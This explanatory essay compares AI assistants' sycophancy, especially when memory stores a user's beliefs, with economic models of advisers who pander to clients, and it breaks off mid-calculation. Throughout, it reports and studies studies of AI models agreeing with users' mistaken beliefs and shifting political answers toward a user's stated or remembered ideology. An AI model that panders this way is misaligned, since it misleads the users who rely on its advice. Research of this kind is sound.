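# Personalization and sycophancy in AI assistants: what the economics of pandering advisers predicts and what the evidence shows

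## Advice, pandering and assistants that remember their users

An adviser panders by shifting advice toward what a client already believes or wants to hear, and away from what the adviser's own information supports. Economists have long modelled pandering in human advisers. Artificial intelligence researchers study the same behaviour, which they call sycophancy, in the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The two subjects now overlap more because these assistants keep notes on their users, so an assistant can have a record of a user's opinion before the user asks anything.

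Suppose a 61-year-old client plans to retire in three years and holds most of her savings in her employer's shares. She thinks the shares are safe because she has worked at the company for twenty years. She is wrong, because a single company's shares can lose most of their value, and if the company fails she will lose her salary as well as most of her savings. She asks a human adviser whether to leave the money where it is. He knows the risk, but he can see how sure she is and wants to keep her account. She then asks an AI assistant the same question. She doesn't repeat her opinion, but she discussed the shares with the assistant in an earlier conversation. Its saved notes record that she retires in three years and that she regards her employer's shares as a safe investment. The software gives the model both notes along with her question.

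### Agreement, tact and honest mistakes

Sycophancy is pandering by an AI model, meaning agreement, validation or praise that the facts do not warrant. Agreement alone does not prove sycophancy. If the client had thought her shares were risky, an adviser who agreed with her would have been right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, builds its definition around this point. It counts only inappropriate agreement, which is endorsing what users assert, want or think of themselves when a good answer would have corrected them, added a caveat or held its ground. Its grading system first labels the user's claim, for instance as valid, unsupported, contested or a matter of values. It then places the model's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply fails only if the claim needed correcting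 and the reply did not correct it. Contradicting a valid claim is a separate fault, "inappropriate pushback". Omission has its own step on the scale, which matters for advice because an adviser who talks at length about retirement income but never mentions the danger of holding shares in only one company has left the client's belief uncorrected.

Tact changes the wording of advice but not the recommendation. "You have done well out of these shares, and I would still sell most of them before you retire" is tactful, and a stranger would get the same advice. If the adviser softens it so much that the client keeps the shares, he is probably pandering, though nobody can say exactly where tact ends and pandering begins.

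Sincere error is harder to tell apart from pandering. Economists call the adviser's own information about the truth his signal, and it is sometimes wrong. An adviser who wrongly believes the shares are safe will agree with a client who thinks so too, and a transcript of the meeting would look the same if he were pandering. Telling the two apart takes a second client, in the same circumstances, who thinks the shares are dangerous. The mistaken adviser tells both clients that the shares are safe, while the panderer tells each what she already thinks. Most of the good evidence on this subject, for people and for models, comes from some version of that comparison.

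Other researchers classify sycophancy differently. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish agreement sycophancy, which flatters the user's self-image, from perspective sycophancy, in which a model frames information through the user's outlook without endorsing anything outright. They acknowledge that deciding when such mirroring becomes excessive is a normative judgment. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether assistants personalize too much, includes a type of sycophancy that only a system with memory can show, in which the model confirms a shared recollection that is not in its stored memory.

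### Needs and beliefs

Personalization means changing an assistant's answers according to information about the particular user. Whether that is good or bad depends heavily on which information changes the answer, as the client's two lines show. Her retirement date is a need, a fact about her situation that should change good advice, since a colleague of 30 with the same shares would have decades to recover from a fall. Her opinion that the shares are safe is a belief about the right answer. Such beliefs mostly should not change the advice, and hers should not because it has no bearing on whether the shares are safe.

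Developers advertise memory with examples about users' needs. In OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, the model returns a generic checklist of compatible parts. With memory, it uses its record of the user's camera, housing and flash units to name the one trigger to buy. Researchers who test for sycophancy instead choose examples in which the assistant remembers a user's beliefs. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who once told the assistant that a teacher had said the Great Wall is visible from space, and who later asks, neutrally, whether it is. They add that liking a city does not make it a country's capital.

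Some of their cases are less clear. They write that a favourite laptop should not outrank a model with better specifications. That is right if the user asked which machine is faster, but if the user asked which one to buy, liking a certain keyboard is a good reason to choose it, and the same stored memory becomes a need. Whether a memory counts as a need therefore depends on the question, so a list of memories cannot be sorted once and for all. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) handle this in *PersistBench* by judging memories and questions in pairs. They also include questions where the memory is needed, so that a model cannot score well by ignoring everything it has on the user.

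There are a few exceptions, where an honest adviser should take a client's beliefs into account. Beliefs show the adviser what to explain, and our client needs to hear about the risk of holding a single share more than most people do. Beliefs can also be evidence. Someone who has spent twenty years inside a firm may know a little about its prospects, so an honest adviser might adjust the advice slightly. People also often state a need and a belief together. If the client says "I couldn't sleep if these fell by a fifth, but they won't", she is the authority on her tolerance for loss but not on whether the shares will fall.

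*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an outline of what real memories contain. It examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. About 52% of the entries contained psychological information. Of those, 73% recorded desires (preferences, wishes, goals) and 11% recorded beliefs, so beliefs appeared in roughly 6% of all entries. That figure is only a rough guide. The sample entry for "belief" describes a user who relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short, which any adviser would consider a need. Entries classed as desires can also easily include opinions.

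Jain and colleagues write that memory features blur the boundary between personalization and sycophancy. But Jain also told MIT News that there are "many ways to personalize models without making them overly agreeable" (*Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). These remarks can both be true if the problem is that assistants adapt to what users believe instead of what they need.

### Cheap talk

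Clients listen to advisers whose interests rarely match their own exactly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of how much they can learn. In its model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check it at the time. She therefore believes it only to the extent that the sender's motives make it credible.

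For example, suppose the adviser knows what share of the client's savings should go into a certain fund, while she considers every figure from 0 to 100% equally likely. She wants to move exactly the right share, but he earns commission on the fund and would like her to move 12 percentage points more. If she took his numbers at face value, he would add 12 to each of them. She knows about the commission, so she would subtract 12. He would then add more, and exact numbers would soon be meaningless.

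She can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose he says only "a little" or "a lot", with the dividing line at 26%. When she hears "a little", she knows the figure is between 0 and 26%, so she moves the middle value, 13%. When she hears "a lot", she moves 63%. If the true figure is exactly 26%, he would like her to move 38%. Both 13% and 63% miss that by 25 points, so he doesn't care which he says. For any lower figure he prefers "a little", and for any higher one "a lot", so he has no reason to lie.

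With a bias of b, written as a fraction, the dividing line t has to satisfy t + b = ½[t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b. The line reaches zero when b is a quarter, and at that bias or above the client learns nothing from any message. Smaller biases allow more precise messages, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same model to test language models as advisers, lists the exact intervals. The last column below, derived from those intervals, gives the client's typical (root-mean-square) error when she acts on the advice.

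| Adviser's bias, in percentage points | Messages he can credibly send | Client's typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact figure | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 8 | 3 | 16 |
| 12 | 2 | 19 |
| 25 or more | 1 (no information) | 29 |

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that talk works differently between parties with common interests than between parties with opposed ones. In 1982, Crawford and Sobel analyzed the cases in between, where interests partly align.

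The adviser in this example does not pander, because he favors the fund whatever the client believes. The client knows the size of his commission and allows for it, so she is not misled on average, but she gets only vague advice. A client who didn't know about the commission would do worse, because she would take his inflated figures at face value. The model produces pandering only if the adviser gains from the client's agreement or good opinion, and economists have found several ways to add such a motive.

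*Truthful AI Advisors* argues that the framework can apply to language models because they meet the conditions of cheap talk. They usually answer after receiving the relevant facts, and they cannot commit in advance to a reporting policy that an outsider could verify.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It works from what it learned in training and the text in its input. Developers use "memory" to mean separate software that saves text about the user and adds it to the model's input later.

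In the first step, software, often the model itself, picks out statements from a conversation and saves them as short sentences. Users seldom ask for this. Dash and colleagues found an explicit request behind only 4% of the entries they studied, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), with 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates, found one behind just under 5%. Dash and colleagues searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed politer requests, but hardly enough to change the conclusion. Most entries follow closely from what the user wrote. When Dash and colleagues had a model check them against the user's full history, it rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and the software saved "User likes Nirvana." Similarly, if a client asked for the case in favour of her employer's shares, the software could record a belief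 she does not hold.

The system then condenses what it has saved. ChatGPT's original memory feature, launched in April 2024, kept a list of separate items. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across many past chats and writes a synthesis. In June 2026 it rebuilt memory around that process. Dreaming also updates the synthesis as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" later becomes "went to Singapore". Both counts of who starts a memory concern individual memory updates, and dreaming relies even less on the user's instructions than those updates do.

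Xiang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the system retrieves memories related in meaning to a new question and the model answers using both the question and those memories. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a simpler design, common in consumer assistants, that skips the search and gives the model the whole list of memories every time.

In the last step, insertion, the assistant adds the memories to the model's input as ordinary text, typically as bullet points in the system context, the background instructions that the model receives before the user's words. In our example, the model receives "regards her employer's shares as a safe investment" even though the client has asked a neutral question. A client's prior includes both what she believes before the advice and how strongly she believes it, but a one-line summary may well keep her opinion and leave out her doubts.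 Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raises inappropriate agreement.

### What the developers store, and what users can switch off

The three largest developers of consumer assistants describe their memory features on help pages current as of autumn 2026: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* with its questions and answers.

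| | What memory draws on | Sensitive subjects | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Can appear if the user shares them | Edit the summary, delete items, turn memory off, open an unpersonalized temporary chat |
| Claude | Topics saved during chats; on paid plans, searches of past chats | Left out by default (health, religion, politics and similar) unless the user opts in | Edit or delete topics, pause or reset memory, turn it off for one chat, go incognito |
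| Gemini | Past chats, turned into "personalised insights"; saved instructions | May be used if the user shared them in chats | Edit the summary, delete a past chat, turn memory off, open a temporary chat |

Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. Assistants differ in how they handle deletion, which a user could easily miss. Deleting a conversation with Claude leaves the memory entries that came from it, whereas Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop personalizing from it. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but doesn't delete the underlying information. OpenAI also warns that the memory summary may leave things out, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. A user can therefore look up much, though perhaps not all, of what her assistant has stored about her. That is still more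 than she could learn about a human adviser's private impressions of her.

These settings let users filter memories by subject and source, as one would expect of controls that grew out of concern for privacy, but not separate needs from beliefs. A user can keep politics out of Claude's memory with one switch, but if she wants it to remember her retirement date and forget her opinion of the shares, she has to find that opinion and delete it by hand.

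### A commission and a training history

Comparing the two advisers requires some assumptions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word "sycophant" to ancient Athens, where it meant someone who brought false accusations for personal gain. They argue that the term assumes a person with a motive, and that studies that don't examine how people perceive a model's answers should use "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead. "Sycophancy" remains the common term, and it does little harm as long as it describes the answers and leaves open what motive, if any, the model has.

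The economic models assume an adviser who knows one thing but benefits from saying another. A human adviser may have read about the risk of holding single shares, but his commission and career can give him a reason to say something else. For a language model, the closest equivalent to private information is the answer it gives when the input doesn't include the user's belief. This measure is imperfect because that answer may be wrong, but researchers can observe it, while they can rarely observe what a human adviser privately thinks.

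For an AI assistant, the motive has two sources. One is training, in which developers rewarded some answers over others partly according to whether people approved of them. The other is the selling firm's need to earn revenue and keep customers. The two may favor different answers, and they affect the assistant at different speeds. A bank that abolishes commissions immediately changes its advisers' incentives. If OpenAI changed the price of a subscription, ChatGPT would answer the question about the shares as before until somebody retrained the model or rewrote its instructions.

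## Advisers who distort advice so as not to look biased

The client in the fund example knew that her adviser earned a commission, so she could allow for it. Most clients are less sure what their adviser gains, so they judge his motives partly by what he recommends. An adviser who expects this has a reason to change his recommendation even if he gains nothing from the sale.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) opens with a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her later advice on other policies. If she cares enough about those policies, she will recommend affirmative action against her own judgment. The policy maker can foresee this, so he learns nothing from the recommendation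 even when she means it.

### Morris's model

Suppose a client is considering a fund and thinks it equally likely to suit her (state 1) or not (state 0). Her adviser sees a noisy signal of the state, which is right more than half the time but not always. He then says "1" (buy) or "0" (don't buy). Morris measures her loss by the square of the gap between her action and the true state, so her best choice is to invest a share of her savings equal to the probability she now gives to state 1.

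The investor doesn't know whether her adviser is good or bad. A good adviser shares her aims exactly, while a bad one wants her to invest as much as possible, whatever the truth is. His reputation is her estimate of the chance that he is good, which she revises after she invests and learns the truth. He then advises her on a second, unrelated decision, and the game ends. Each player weights the two decisions separately, and the more weight the adviser puts on the second, the more he cares about his reputation.

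Morris works backward from the second decision, which is the last. Advisers no longer need to protect their reputations then, so a good adviser reports his signal and a bad one says "1" whatever his signal. Suppose signals are right 80% of the time. If the decision maker is certain that the adviser is good, she invests 80% after hearing "1". If she thinks there is only an even chance that he is good, she invests 60%. A good adviser therefore wants a good reputation even if he has no vanity or career concerns, because it gives his later advice more influence.

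### A worked example

In an example with 200 advisers, 100 are good and 100 are bad. Signals about whether a fund suits the client are right 80% of the time. Good advisers report their signals truthfully, while bad advisers always say "1", meaning that the fund is suitable. If the fund is suitable, 80 good advisers and all 100 bad ones say "1", so an adviser who said "1" is good with probability 80/180, or 0.44. If it is unsuitable, only 20 good advisers and all 100 bad ones say "1", and the probability falls to 20/120, or 0.17. Only good advisers say "0", so saying it raises an adviser's reputation (the probability of being good) from 0.50 to 1, whether or not the advice was correct.

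Being right limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. An adviser who says "1" looks worse afterwards in every case, because bad advisers say it more often than good ones do. Write r for his reputation beforehand, g for the accuracy of signals and n for the fraction of "0" signals after which a bad adviser says "1" anyway. His reputation after a correct "1" is then

rg / (rg + (1 − r)[g + (1 − g)n]),

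which is less than r whenever n is above zero. After an incorrect "1" it is

r(1 − g) / (r(1 − g) + (1 − r)[1 − g + gn]).

When a good adviser's signal is 1, the best investment given what he knows is 80%. The client invests 60% if he reports the signal truthfully and 20% if he lies. By Morris's measure, her expected loss is 0.20 if he tells the truth and 0.52 if he lies, so honesty reduces the expected loss on the present decision by 0.32. Lying gives him a perfect reputation, which reduces the expected loss on the next decision by about 0.026. He will therefore tell the truth unless the next decision matters more than about twelve times as much as this one. It could matter that much if it stands for every later occasion when he hopes to be heard.

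### How reputation disciplines a bad adviser

The example assumes that bad advisers always say "1". With these numbers, that is their best policy only if the second decision matters to them at most about one and a half times as much as the first. If it matters more, a bad adviser still says "1" whenever his signal is 1, but after a signal of 0 he sometimes tells the truth in order to look good. If the second decision matters ten times as much to him as the first, he lies after only about a quarter of signals of 0.

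| What the client hears, and later learns | Reputation if bad advisers always say "1" | Reputation if they lie after a quarter of "0" signals |
|---|---|---|
| "1", and it was right | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| "1", and it was wrong | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| "0" | 1.00 | 0.57 |

When bad advisers sometimes say "0" too, it no longer proves that an adviser is good, so a good adviser gains much less by saying it falsely. He would now lie only if the next decision mattered more than fifty times as much as this one. A bad adviser who tries to improve his reputation thus makes it easier for a good one to be honest.

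Morris separates three effects of letting the client learn about her adviser. The discipline effect is that bad advisers slant their advice less, and the sorting effect is that the client learns something about whom to trust. Both help her. The political correctness effect, in which good advisers withhold what they know, hurts her. Any of the three can dominate. If good advisers tell the truth anyway, learning about her adviser can only help the client.

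### Why enough concern for the future destroys all information

Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the client learns nothing from the first round of advice. Suppose she did learn something. A good adviser with so much at stake later would say "1" only if it barely hurt his reputation, which requires good and bad advisers to say "1" about equally often. But then a bad adviser could say "1" every time with little harm to his reputation, and he would, because it raises her investment. He would then say it far more often than a good adviser does, which contradicts that requirement. So the client must ignore the advice.

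This is odd, because a stronger wish to prove one's good faith usually makes it easier to prove, since people can show they are sincere by making a sacrifice. Here the sacrifice shrinks as more advisers make it. When most good advisers say "0" regardless of their signals, the client hardly reacts to "0", so one more false "0" does little harm and is easier to justify. The client allows for this, so her decisions become less informed but not slanted on average.

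The result depends on several assumptions. If the adviser's information were perfect, the client could treat any wrong statement as proof of bad faith, and an adviser who cared enough about the future would tell the truth. An adviser who likes telling the truth, even to a client who doesn't believe him, is also more likely to stay honest. If the client thinks bad advisers are as likely to push "0" as "1", neither answer makes an adviser look biased, and honest advice can survive. Morris adds that with more than two possible answers, a client who suspects bias in both directions would instead lead advisers to favor the middle ones.

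### A laboratory test

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a one-round version of this logic on 80 students at Indiana University. In each of four sessions, ten students played consultants and ten played clients. A consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was good, and recommended one. The client could follow the recommendation or take a third option worth a random amount between $0 and $10, which only the client knew. The consultant earned nothing if the client took the third option.

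Every group played four versions of the game, each for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In the baseline, the consultant earned $8 from either project. In the second version, he earned $10 from A and $5 from B, and the client knew it. In the third, each consultant was equally likely to have the biased or the equal pay scheme, and the client didn't know which. In the last, pay was equal again, but the client was known to lean toward A because a good A was worth $10 to her and a good B only $5. The table gives the results for the last five rounds of each version.

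| Version, and consultant's pay | Falsely recommended A | Falsely recommended B | Clients accepted A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, known | 11% | 10% | 81% / 76% |
| Higher pay for A, known | 41% | 13% | 45% / 77% |
| Uncertain: consultant in fact biased | 56% | 19% | 52% / 72% |
| Uncertain: consultant in fact unbiased | 13% | 51% | 52% / 72% |
| Equal pay, client leans to A | 62% | 3% | 58% / 45% |

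When clients couldn't tell who was biased, unbiased consultants, who had no financial reason to prefer B, recommended it in about half the cases where A was better. They did so because clients were suspicious of A and more likely to reject it. The consultants learned to do this over successive rounds, which fits a calculated response better than a misunderstanding of the rules.

The last row of the table shows pandering most clearly, because the commission had been removed. The consultants earned the same from both projects, and the clients knew that. The consultants still recommended A in 62% of the cases where B was better, because clients who liked A were easier to persuade of it.

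Clients corrected for only part of this distortion. They discounted recommendations of A when they suspected a bias toward it, but they didn't clearly discount recommendations of B, even though unbiased consultants were by then pushing it. Given how often consultants lied, a client who cared only about average earnings should have accepted B 66% of the time. Clients accepted it 72% of the time, but the gap is small, and Chung and Harbaugh warn against reading much into it.

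The experiment also had only four independent observations, despite its 80 students, because players in a session learned from one another and the analysis treats each session as a single observation. Most of the predicted differences appeared in all four sessions and so reached a p-value of 1/16, the lowest the main test can produce with four observations. The versions always came in the same order, so biased consultants may have carried a habit of lying from the second version into the third. Even the "unbiased" consultants wanted a sale, whereas Morris's good adviser wants only what the client wants. The experiment supports his account of why an honest party avoids the suspicious answer, but it doesn't test whether concern for later advice is enough to produce that behavior.

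### Known and uncertain bias

In Chung and Harbaugh's data, consultants gave false recommendations about 27% of the time, averaged over the two projects, when all of them were biased and clients knew it. This rose to about 34% when only half were biased but nobody knew which half, though learned habits may account for part of the rise.

*Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2017) derives a strong form of this for politicians, who make the decisions themselves. Voters may do better with a "known devil", a politician whose views they know differ from theirs, than with an "unknown angel", who may share their views but has to keep proving it. The paper's example is Richard Nixon's opening to China. A president with more moderate views might not have gone, for fear of seeming soft on communism.

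They point out that this can't happen in Morris's own model. A bad adviser there always wants the highest possible action, so a client who has identified him learns nothing from him, and no adviser can be worse than that. But an adviser with a milder bias, like the one with the known commission in the fund example, could still give her vague but useful advice. In a combination of the two models, she would do better with him than with a perfectly well-meaning adviser who is too worried about his reputation to tell her anything. This is one argument for making advisers disclose their motives.

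### Blunt advice and suppressed evidence

*Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) shows that advisers who give advice that makes them look biased don't always believe it. The paper adds a third round of advice to Morris's model, and a few advisers who always tell the truth. A bad adviser may then report truthfully when the state is 0, to pass for one of these honest advisers. A good adviser can distinguish himself from the bad one by falsely saying "1". The client gets bad advice once but learns early whom to trust, which can leave her better off on balance. The distortion never appears in a two-round model and needs fairly special conditions, so it is evidence that bluntness can be strategic, but weaker evidence that it usually is.

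Advisers may distort their advice even when they hold evidence that the client can check, because disclosing it can reveal something about the adviser. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) opens with the economist Roland Fryer's allegation that Harvard faculty told him not to publish data showing no racial disparity in police use of high-level force. In Orzach's model, advisers can hide evidence but not invent it. They suppress it if they care enough about looking unbiased and if biased advisers would be more likely to disclose such evidence. An adviser can avoid this problem by committing to a disclosure rule before seeing the results, as researchers do when they register a plan of analysis. Anyone who refuses to promise full disclosure then looks biased, so biased and unbiased advisers both promise it.

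### An assistant whose users look for bias

Users of AI assistants also look for bias, especially in politics. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as leaning left. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral and led more users to trust them. Hall suggests that companies could measure how users perceive their models and adjust the models in response.

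Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has rewarded in training, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This goal concerns the model's reputation, or what people conclude about it, while most of the company's other goals, such as accuracy and giving the best case for each side, concern the answer itself.

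Morris's model suggests what a goal of this kind might do once an assistant knows its user, though this is an inference that his paper doesn't discuss. Many political questions depend on values, so the truth is never revealed and a user can judge an assistant only by what it says. In the worked example, 50 good advisers and 100 bad ones would say "1" across the two states, so saying "1" would lower an adviser's reputation from one half to one third.

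Suppose half of an assistant's users suspect it of leaning left, half suspect it of leaning right, and both groups give their suspicion the same probability. A left-leaning answer lowers its reputation to one third among users who suspect a left bias and raises it to 1 among the others, for an average of two thirds. A right-leaning answer gives the same average. An assistant that doesn't know who is asking therefore has no reputational reason to prefer either side. If a balanced answer is available, it is the safest, as in Morris's remark about crowding toward the middle.

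When users were anonymous, the pressure to appear fair favored neutral answers. If the assistant remembers a user's politics, the same pressure could favor answers that lean toward that user's own side. A left-leaning answer would considerably damage the assistant's reputation with a conservative who suspects it of a left bias, while a right-leaning answer would do no damage. The reverse would hold for a progressive who suspects a right bias.

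This argument has two weak points. First, a balanced answer might clear the assistant of suspicion just as well as agreement would. The pressure to avoid looking biased would then push it past neutrality only if users with strong views saw balance itself as a sign of bias against them. Second, the argument assumes users don't know the assistant is adapting to them. A user who knew would give it little credit for agreeing with her, much as Morris's client gives an adviser little credit for saying "0" when every adviser says it.

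### What the political tests measure

Of the tests of political even-handedness that developers have published, the one in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closest to addressing this question. It asks five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One question about the Mexican border includes a condemnation of "racist border militarization", and another includes the claim that the country is "being invaded". A second model grades the answers for five faults, including "user escalation", meaning language that mirrors and amplifies the political stance in the question. Under OpenAI's standard, a model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should not change with the slant of the question.

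OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones, with the most on charged liberal questions. Amplifying the user's slant was one of the three most common faults. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 responses in real traffic showed any sign of political bias, which it attributed partly to users rarely asking slanted political questions. These results partly fit the inference, because answers moved toward the slant of the question. But users who ask a charged question are also requesting something different from those who ask a neutral one, so the test can't show how a model would answer a neutral question if it had a record of the user's politics.

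Anthropic tests whether a model helps equally well with requests from opposing political perspectives, using 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on one topic. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its newer 5.5 models 99% in October 2026. The site, which is run by software, also tried 36 pairs of its own on two of those models, and a grader from another company judged the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs.

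A model can pander and still score high on this test. The even-handedness score measures whether a model treats both sides with the same depth and care, and a model would do so if it gave conservatives a well-argued conservative answer and progressives an equally well-argued progressive one. Anthropic's separate count of answers that acknowledge opposing views would be more likely to reveal this pandering. Those results were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5, but some of the requests ask for a one-sided essay, so a low figure isn't necessarily a fault. Like OpenAI's test, this one varies the request and not a stored profile of the user.

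Outside audits mostly measure a model's political slant when it knows nothing about the user, and their results disagree. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a test for the Washington Post, found that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a much larger study of about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 Swedish political issues. In that study, GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. The two projects used different questions, tasks and countries. A model can evidently look slanted in one test and balanced in another even when it knows nothing about the user.

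In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, but varied a short biography of the person asking. Every model with enough data moved in the liberal direction when the biography called the user liberal and in the conservative direction when it called the user conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. Even without a biography, replacing a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of paired questions for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed commercial ones.

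If a biography describes the user only as "conservative", the model has to guess the user's opinion on the question at hand. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of identity and opinion separately. They gave 13 models news items on 450 policy dilemmas, along with a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Some models shifted more in response to the group and others in response to the opinion, and a model's sensitivity to one didn't predict its sensitivity to the other. Training a model to resist stated opinions could therefore leave it responsive to a stored line about the user's politics. Jain and colleagues studied a related case, in which models infer the user's politics from earlier conversations.

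These experiments show that answers move toward the user's side, as the inference predicts, but a model trained to please would also shift toward a conservative's views, whether or not she suspected it of bias. To separate the explanations, a researcher could keep the user's politics fixed and vary only her suspicion, telling the model in some trials that she thinks AI assistants lean left and in others that she thinks they lean right. If the model is trying to look unbiased, its answers should move away from whichever bias she suspects, even when that takes them away from her own views.

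## Advisers who agree with the client in order to look competent

Morris's good adviser worries that the client will think he is biased. Even an adviser known to be impartial has to worry about looking incompetent. Clients can rarely see how much an adviser knows, so they judge it by comparing what he tells them with what they already think. This gives him a reason to agree with them even if he earns no commission and doesn't care what they decide.

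### Pay that depends on the manager's opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found this problem inside firms. A manager wants a worker to find something out, but the worker will make the effort only if his pay depends on the quality of his answer. If nobody will ever learn the right answer, the manager has little to judge his work by except her own rough estimate. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, summarizes the model as one in which the manager rewards the worker according to how close his estimate comes to hers.

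Suppose the worker is estimating how long a building project will take. His estimates are typically off by 10 days and the manager's by 20. If he has no idea what she thinks, his best guess at her figure is his own honest estimate, since both are estimating the same thing. Careful work brings him closer to the truth, and so on average closer to her estimate. In this case, her pay scheme gets him to work carefully and report honestly.

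Now suppose his own work points to 100 days, but a remark of hers suggests that she expects about 80. Such remarks typically miss her actual opinion by 22 days. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and nobody has other information, an honest worker would treat the remark as weak evidence about the project and report 98 days. A worker who wants to match her figure would report 90. The second worker gives the remark half the weight because it predicts her opinion as well as his own research does.

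The manager can't correct for this, because she doesn't know what he has learned about her opinion. Making the reward smaller doesn't help either, since any reward for closeness is enough to make him report 90. A flat wage would remove his reason to bias the estimate, but also his reason to spend a week on it. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest, and that managers are likely to make more decisions themselves.

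Overcoming Bias adds that a worker in this position will also spend effort finding out what the manager thinks, which is a waste from the manager's point of view. An AI assistant can have the user's opinion in memory without this effort.

The conflict between effort and honesty may come from the simple form of the pay scheme. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) prove that better-designed contracts, called integrity contracts, can secure both. In the building example, the manager might ask the worker for both his own estimate and his guess at hers, then base his pay on how well the average of the two predicts her actual figure. He could then report 100 and 80 without losing anything. Such a contract is hard for the manager to design, though, because she has to know how reliable each piece of information is.

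### Why agreement looks like knowledge

Prendergast's manager chooses to pay for agreement. Clients may reward it without any such scheme, and they can be right to do so. If a newspaper reported that Elvis Presley was alive, most readers would lower their opinion of the newspaper, because a bad newspaper is much more likely to print that than a good one. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro built a model on this reasoning in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In the model, some news sources learn the truth and report it, while others get a noisy signal and want the audience to think they are the better kind. A source that agrees with the audience's existing beliefs is more likely to be well informed, so an audience that reasons correctly will think better of it.

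The following example uses a similar set-up with invented numbers. A homeowner asks a surveyor whether her roof needs replacing (R) or can be left alone (L). She thinks R is true with probability 0.7. Half of all surveyors are experts, who are always right and always say what they find. The rest are ordinary surveyors, whose signals are right 80% of the time. Ordinary surveyors initially consider R and L equally likely, so one who gets an L signal is 80% sure that the roof can be left alone. They earn nothing from roofing work and want only to be taken for experts.

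Suppose first that every surveyor reports honestly and the owner never learns the truth. By her reckoning, an expert will say R 70% of the time. An ordinary surveyor will say it 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because his mistakes pull his answers toward an even split. When she hears R, the probability that she is dealing with an expert becomes

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.62) = 0.53,

and when she hears L it becomes

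0.3 / (0.3 + 0.38) = 0.44.

Both surveyors started at 0.50. The client has made no mistake and doesn't want to be flattered, but she still rates a surveyor who agrees with her nine points higher than one who doesn't. An ordinary surveyor with an L signal would therefore say R.

### How much checking keeps an adviser honest

Now suppose that with probability q a builder later opens up the roof and the owner learns whether the surveyor was right. Experts are always right and ordinary surveyors are right 80% of the time, so a correct report raises the surveyor's reputation to 1/1.8, or 0.56, whichever answer he gave, and a wrong report lowers it to 0.

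An ordinary surveyor with an L signal compares two expected reputations:

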